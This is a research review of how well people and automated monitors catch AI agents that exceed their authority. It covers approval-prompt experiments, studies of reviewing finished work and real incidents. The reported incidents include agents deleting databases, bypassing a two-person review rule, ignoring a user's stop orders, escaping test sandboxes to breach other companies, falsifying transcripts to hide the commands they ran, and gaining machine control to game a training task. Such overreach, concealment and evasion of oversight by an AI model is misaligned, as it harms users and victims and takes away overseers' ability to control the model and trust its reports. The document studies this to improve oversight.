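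A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers refused (13.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%). An automated check, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

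Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear, or how many testers saw it late. If the testers who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

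Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%), the testers alone stopped 143, and the two together stopped 943 (89.6%). The testers added so little partly because they did especially badly on the commands that the check missed. They refused 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which makes a human approver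 a weak backup for this kind of software.

The total of 943 is also based on the assumption that the check and the person can each stop a command alone. If the check only flags commands for the person to decide on, and people decide as these testers did, the two together stop 137. Claude Code works somewhere between these two arrangements. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed, but it may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user about each action.

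### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers let it run longer without interruption. It also chose the commands and announced the result together with the product change that the result supports. No independent group has repeated the experiment.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. A developer whose own company's database was at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Even if real users stopped dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half the share that the check stopped.

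More seriously, Anthropic does not report the testers' false alarm rate, meaning how often they refused harmless commands. Somebody who refused one prompt in seven without reading any would also have caught about 14% of the dangerous commands. The decline during the session is also harder to interpret without the false alarm rate, because testers who were settling in may have refused more prompts of every kind at first.

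*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering article, has the closest available figure for the automated check. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that Claude Code had taken for Anthropic's staff. That was an earlier version of the check, so the rate may not apply to the one that caught 89%.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 25 harmless actions in a session has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁵) of having at least one wrongly blocked. At the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

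The earlier article also reports a test of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, such as deleting too much after a vague request to tidy up. The check missed 17% of them. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. People therefore catch some overreach in real work, but the set leaves out actions nobody noticed, so it can't show what share they catch.

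Anthropic wrote in that article that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they are much more careful than most of the testers were.

### What users do with real prompts

People approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's August figures, compared with 93% in the earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9% of them.

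The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Rejecting a plan rarely means catching a danger, since the user may only want the work done differently. Still, the contrast shows that users of this tool often say no to something they have read. A plan describes the user's own goal in ordinary language and comes up once, while a developer may face hundreds of prompts in a day.

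Many actions never reach a person. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without an approval prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users stopped 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, users would stop about 10% overall.

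*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had told the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

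Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, and people who work on risky systems may prefer to approve actions by hand. The comparison would also be misleading if the safety systems were more likely to flag one type of session than the other.

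Developers say they are more careful than these figures suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

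A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The survey recruited partly through Reddit, LinkedIn and the researchers' own contacts, so it may overrepresent people with an interest in the subject. Its 47.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, since somebody can read a request carefully and still not understand what the command does. But if most developers examined destructive commands closely, more than one tester in seven should have stopped a clearly dangerous one.

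### An experiment in which people did better

People caught far more in a test that used everyday actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed results from 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain-language description of what each action would do, including the amount of money or the recipient.

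The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly telling the two apart. The 5.9% is a false alarm rate for people, which Anthropic's experiment lacks. Participants took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

They caught some actions far more often than others. They refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to confirm the flight only 12% of the time. Yan counts the call as overreach because it was outside the assigned task, though many people would welcome it. Excluding the call, the share of overreach they blocked rises to about 68%.

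These supervisors would do worse in real work, where overreach is rarer than in this test. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and about 87% of the supervisors' refusals were correct. If one action in 100 were overreach and people kept the same detection and false alarm rates, only about 9% of their refusals would be correct. Those rates would probably change too, since someone who has seen 99 harmless requests is likely to pay less attention to the next. Yan's session also ended after 18 prompts, well short of the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

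A second group of 44 people saw fewer prompts because a language model reviewed the 18 actions first. It let eight necessary actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. They still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who judged all 18 actions, though the groups were too small to show that this difference is real.

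This result is directly relevant to the two ways of combining a person with an automated check. Even a model that detects every violation does not prevent the ones a person then approves. In Yan's experiment, the person made the final decision, and almost half of the violations the model caught went ahead.

A third group of 35 people set their own rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), they told the assistant to act freely, ask first or never do it. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about. Yan can't say why they approved so much. Some of the strictest people had already blocked actions with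 a "never" rule, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts but can't explain why the group blocked less in total.

The experiment's main limitation is its lack of realism. The day was scripted, nobody's money or data was at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with its own rules after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The findings come from one researcher and have not yet been replicated.

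Few other experiments count both missed misbehaviour and false alarms. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes that records how often students catch planted misbehaviour and how often they flag clean requests. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

Supervisors do much worse when the agent misleads them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people agents that an attacker had turned against their users, and only 8.6% noticed.

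### Checking the finished work

Supervisors can also let an agent work undisturbed and then check what it produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers do this, and that they also set limits in advance, plan with the agent and watch it work. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

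Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what happens when that guarantee fails. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described accepting work without really examining it. Some realised this only later, when something went wrong. One said they looked closely at an agent's work only when it failed.

The researchers then asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, which they knew covered only basic functions.

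Participants supervising an AI agent found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), but the rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed code that ignored refunds when adding up a member's bill, while only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes if one began at the moment the other ended.

There is no comparable detection rate for the visible failures, because a comment beside the failed check pointed out the problem and nobody could hand in the work until the checks passed. Participants noticed these failures easily, but they had little chance to miss them. The comparison is still useful because it shows that people respond well to a warning, but much less well when they have to realise for themselves that something needs checking.

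Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed one, and their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

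Most of the participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but examined a risk that mattered for the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, understood what it meant in 30, and then fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop, from 65 tasks to 40, came from checking the wrong thing, for instance by running the supplied example again or telling the agent to "check" its own code.

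This makes survey answers about review less reassuring, because people can review an agent's work and still miss most silent defects. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% of practitioners said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they read its logs or the record of its reasoning.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28% in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the result suggests that reviewers do better once they learn what they have missed, and workplaces seldom tell them.

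A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

These were errors in short pieces of code, not actions outside the agent's authority. Finding unauthorised actions in finished work is harder in one respect, because the programmers could compare the code with a full list of requirements, whereas a supervisor seldom has a list of everything an agent was not supposed to do.

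### Does a clearer display help?

An agent's record of its steps can run to many pages, so supervisors might not find the agent's mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to improve the record. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser.

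In the first study, people used the agent with its existing display, which lists each step with screenshots and summaries. They could correct its plan and take over the browser, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

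The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They wrongly doubted or rejected 8% of correct answers with the flowchart, 17% with the linked text and none with the specification. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier questions, and each percentage for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

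In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and compared this version with the existing display. Each participant judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

With the new display, people recognised wrong answers faster, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 (*g* = -0.65). Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73% (*g* = 0.18). When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85). All these estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The intervals for speed and accuracy include zero effect, and the one for confidence only just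 excludes it.

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two of 24 with the old display and none with the new one. The new display may therefore have reduced false alarms, but it did not improve the detection rate.

The researchers wrote the display's content by hand, based on the agent's account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. A real product would probably work in a similar way, and this could plausibly explain the extra confidence.

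The table shows the rates from the controlled tests. "Bad" means a dangerous command, an action beyond the task, defective code or a wrong answer, depending on the experiment.

| Experiment | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Yan, people approve every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
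| Yan, a model decides which actions to ask about | 39% | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | A third, plus a third that failed visibly | 39% | Not given |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | Two-thirds | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old display | Half | 54% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | Half | 54% | 0% |

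Anthropic's testers had the lowest rate, and theirs was the only experiment in which the bad case was rare. The bad case was also one of the least subtle, since the command was clearly dangerous and the testers only had to read it. In the Microsoft studies of finished answers, the participants' entire job was to judge whether the agent was right. An employee who has other work to do is unlikely to beat their 54%, at least on answers as hard to check as these. The rates come from different tasks and people, so they can't be used to tell which method of supervision is best.

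### Noticing without stopping

A case counts as missed in a detection rate if the person lets it through, even if they saw what was wrong. Before the simulated day in Yan's study, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle certain actions. The group that set its own rules later received prompts for 56 cases of overreach that its members had said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. Almost half of the group approved at least one, and the group still reported a strong sense of control.

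Participants in the Microsoft studies also noticed problems and let them pass. During the aquarium task, one saw that the agent was not using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed an error in a list of recipes and thought it acceptable. That may be sensible for recipes, but an employee can also decide to overlook an agent opening a colleague's files.

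The organisation may then have no way of telling that anything went wrong. If an employee refuses an agent's request, nobody else learns that the agent tried unless the software records refusals and somebody reads them. None of these experiments measured whether participants would tell anyone. If the employee approves the request, the log shows that a person consented, but not whether they read the prompt. In Yan's group with its own rules, 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead would look authorised to an auditor who relied on such a log.

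## When agents went beyond their authority in real organisations, who noticed?

Outside experiments, where researchers plant the violations, we know only about incidents that somebody noticed and made public. In the fullest account, OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents did serious harm, but the victim announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

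### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

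People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an early version of the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the board stayed in use.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

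The third sign came on 5 July, when another alert went off after the agents' traffic had crashed that server. This time responders found that the agents had given themselves administrator control. The responders took the server offline the same day and changed how agents could use its replacement. The incident response leaders still did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had internet access and a new message board.

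Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but the people who could have ordered a wider shutdown did not know about it.

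The decision on 27 June is the most instructive of the three, because the responders had read the alert and correctly identified its source. They were looking at a hacking test, where some hacking is expected, so they may have taken the scanning for part of the exercise. Alerts about suspicious behaviour are much less useful when the approved work also looks suspicious.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

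The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's own systems. At first nothing linked this to Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

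OpenAI's live monitoring therefore caught a later intrusion into its own systems, but not the breach of Hugging Face. The link came from a search of stored files and from Hugging Face's own investigation. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might still have found the credentials, but it would have had to work out for itself what the agents had done with them.

OpenAI's time to discovery was nine days if counted from 11 July, and 55 days if counted from 26 May, when the agents first got onto the internet through the internal server. Somebody at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access at about the time it began, but time to discovery is usually defined as if an organisation learns everything at once.

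OpenAI says its new monitoring, in which a model examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, it used such monitoring mostly on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs. The claim about the page is plausible, but OpenAI tested it on an incident whose details it already knew. The page would also have gone to staff who had looked at an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

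OpenAI's new rule on responding to serious alerts may matter more. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

All these dates come from OpenAI's own account. METR examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but its remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models during the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text.

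### Cases from other companies

The breach at WorkOS, which sells login and user-management tools to software developers, followed a similar course. An AI agent first got into one of the company's internal sales tools on 25 October 2026. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), an employee noticed unusually heavy use on 30 October, by which time the agent had finished copying customer records in bulk. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the bulk copying to the same day. WorkOS took five days to notice the intruder, though it probably noticed the copying within hours.

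WorkOS disclosed the incident on 2 November without knowing whose agent was responsible. A security researcher then came forward and said the agent had escaped from their test environment. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked the technical evidence and agreed. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) names the researcher's agent as the source. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that WorkOS acknowledged detecting the incident late.

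The agent ran on ARTEX, a freely available tool that tests a system's defences by attacking it. Criminals and state-backed groups also use ARTEX, and to the victim, an escaped test can look the same as a deliberate attack. If the researcher had kept quiet, WorkOS would probably have recorded an ordinary hack, and the case would not appear in any list of agents that exceeded their authority.

Users tend to find out faster when an agent destroys something. In July 2025, a company founder told the coding agent Replit to make no changes, but it deleted his company's live database. He learned of the deletion only afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message Replit then produced, which began, "I deleted the entire database without permission". In 2026, another coding agent, Cursor, deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS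 in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues also describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon normally requires two people to approve such changes, but the agent had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed the rule. It was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

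The Hacker News' *Why "Shady AI" is Security's Next Big Governance Problem* (2026) reports that an agent at Meta posted unapproved advice in an internal forum in March 2026, and that sensitive data was then accessible to unauthorised engineers for over two hours.

An agent can also do harm quietly over a longer period. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant at an unnamed company that sent a file of company passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. In one session, the assistant's output acknowledged the leak and recommended changing the passwords. A monitoring product from the security company NordLayer recorded the sessions. NordLayer supplied the account, which also serves as advertising for the product it sells.

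### When somebody stopped the agent

People intervened in time to make a difference in only a few of the known cases. A director at Meta who works on keeping AI systems aligned with people's intentions was watching when an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. She ended the process when she got to her computer, but by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

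A volunteer who maintains a software project did better. An agent built on OpenClaw proposed a change, and he rejected it because AI had produced it. The change needed his approval, so he did not have to act quickly. But the agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination, with no approval step to stop it.

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders read an alert the day it was raised and soon stopped the running ExploitGym tests. This ended an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that was already well advanced, so the monitor limited the damage but did not prevent it.

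The table sets out the cases by who noticed. A dash means that the accounts cited here don't settle the point.

| Case | Date of the act | Date of discovery | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | About the same date | Staff: an internal team | Little or none |
| The same agents take control of an internal server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | Live monitor, after the server crashed | 9 days |
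| Breach of Hugging Face, discovered by Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Victim | Up to 5 days |
| The same breach, discovered by OpenAI | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Later search of files, with the victim's help | 9 days |
| Agents break into more of OpenAI's systems | 19 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | Live monitor | Same day |
| Agent copies WorkOS customer records | From 25 October 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Victim: an employee | 5 days |
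| Replit deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | July 2025 | Supervisor, once it was done | — |
| Kiro takes an Amazon service offline | December 2025 | December 2025 | — | — (outage of about 13 hours) |
| Cursor deletes PocketOS's database | 2026 | 2026 | — | — (deletion took about 9 seconds) |
| Meta's agent posts advice unasked | March 2026 | March 2026 | — | — (data open for over 2 hours) |
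| OpenClaw deletes a director's emails | 2026 | While it happened | Supervisor | None |
| Coding assistant sends out passwords | Over three weeks | — | Live monitor: a vendor's product | — |

Five of the 12 rows come from one episode at OpenAI, so the table can't show how often each kind of overseer succeeds. It does suggest that detection depends on the type of harm. Someone who depends on a database will usually notice when it disappears. In the cases where detection took several days, the agents were reading, copying or gaining control while everything kept working. OpenAI's responders found the agents' administrator access only after the server had crashed.

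ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. This oversimplifies the OpenAI case, where monitors raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Those alerts worked, and the weak point was how people interpreted them.

### What the agent's own account is worth

In three of the cases (Replit, PocketOS and the leaked passwords), the agent wrote that it had done something wrong. An organisation can't rely on such admissions. The chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that an agent that has deleted data or bypassed a control will sometimes report that the task went fine.

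METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. A model graded each one for overreach and deception. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". Applying it is the difficult part for most users. The list also seems to rest on incidents from before the summer, and the Hugging Face agents went further. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from that episode, by making the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the falsification it saw was small in scale.

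OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator who searches old logs should check whether the agent could have written to them.

Searching old logs can find a lot that nobody noticed at the time. After the breach, OpenAI used models to review millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In one training run, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular timestamp, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the breach.

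### What a larger set of incidents shows

A dozen cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong. Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total, for those that involved agents. They removed duplicates, checked 950 candidates against the original news reports, and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed in its interactions with people.

They then sorted the failures into 12 types, and an incident could belong to more than one. To test the categories, two researchers separately coded 139 incidents. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also classed each incident as low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, or high autonomy, where the system acted by itself between points of human involvement.

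The table gives the types that bear most directly on oversight. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
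| Somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Somebody tried to stop it or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Users could not tell what the system was doing | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

Somebody eventually noticed all 152 incidents in the second row, since they reached a public database. The Deloitte report with invented references is included because an outsider found the errors only after publication. Another incident was a fault in software from Lovable, an AI service that builds applications. Its agent wrote an access check that worked backwards, letting in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

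The figure of 152 therefore counts errors that people noticed too late. It doesn't mean that 22% of agent errors escape notice.

The third row shows the clearest contrast, and the individual cases fit it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react. In another case, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the export appeared in the log only after the data had left. Even an alert, competent supervisor is little help when the first sign of trouble appears after the action is complete.

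Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the size of these differences, for good reason. The high-autonomy incidents mostly come from the later years of a record that runs from 2016 to 2026, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology. Their definition of an agent is also broad enough to include Amazon's Alexa, the Bing chatbot and Tesla's driver-assistance system, few of which resemble software that works inside a company's systems. And journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an agent that opened a folder without permission.

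### Why the record can't give a detection rate

Wang and colleagues say that their record rarely includes failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody ever noticed. Leaving out the internal catches makes monitors and supervisors look worse at noticing failures than they are, but leaving out the unnoticed cases makes everyone look better at it.

To illustrate how large the distortion could be, suppose that agents exceed their authority 1,000 times in a year and that the chance of a case becoming public depends on who notices it.

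| Who notices | Cases | Share that becomes public | Cases in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor or reviewer, who stops the act | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| The user supervising the agent | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Staff who search the logs later | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| A victim or other outsider | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Nobody | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 58 |

Victims and outsiders noticed only 5% of all cases in this example, but they account for 30 of the 58 public cases (52%). A reader of the public record would conclude that internal oversight hardly works, although it stopped 400 cases. If 3,000 cases had gone unnoticed instead of 300, the public record would contain the same 58 cases, but the share that anybody noticed would fall from 70% to 19%.

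The record also depends on who chooses to publish. Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 come from its own tests of models, 21 from documents that Anthropic published about three of its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with how much it publishes than with how its agents behave compared with other companies' agents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

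Even public incidents are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues tested their search by sampling 280 of the 2,775 database records it had passed over, and found that 23 (8.2%) should have been included. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified.

There may be many more cases inside the AI companies. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of breaches by their agents to investigate. It also mentions a case that became public in September 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents broke into a national healthcare database in Australia during a research task. The figure of tens of thousands is uncertain, and "breach" could cover anything from a blocked connection to a stolen file. If 1% of 10,000 breaches were serious, there would be 100 serious cases, several times the number in the table of individual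 cases.

To estimate how often its agents exceed their authority and how often it notices, an organisation would have to review sessions that nobody has complained about. Suppose a firm's agents ran 50,000 sessions last year, and reviewers carefully read 500 chosen at random and found five in which an agent had exceeded its authority. The firm could then estimate about 500 such sessions in total. If it had known of 40 before the review, it had noticed about 8% of them. With only five cases in the sample, the true total could plausibly be between about 160 and 1,200, and the reviewers would miss some cases too. OpenAI's review of its past runs was far larger, but it looked for behaviour that the company already knew about from the breach.

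## Under what conditions are people reliable overseers?

In controlled tests, supervisors of AI agents have caught anywhere from under 10% to about 65% of the bad actions and wrong answers that researchers showed them. A higher share doesn't always mean better judgement, because a supervisor who refuses everything catches every bad action but also stops all the useful work. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, therefore measures how well people tell bad cases from good ones separately from how readily they object.

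### Sensitivity and criterion

When an agent proposes a command, the reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous it is. Dangerous commands usually seem more dangerous than harmless ones, but some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds, in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is how dangerous a command must seem before the reviewer objects, so a reviewer with a high criterion rarely objects.

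If the impressions of each kind follow bell curves of equal width, both quantities can be calculated from the detection rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50% and negative for anything lower.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of all prompts. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5, since z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88. A reviewer with that sensitivity, shown a harmless and a dangerous command side by side, would pick out the dangerous one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

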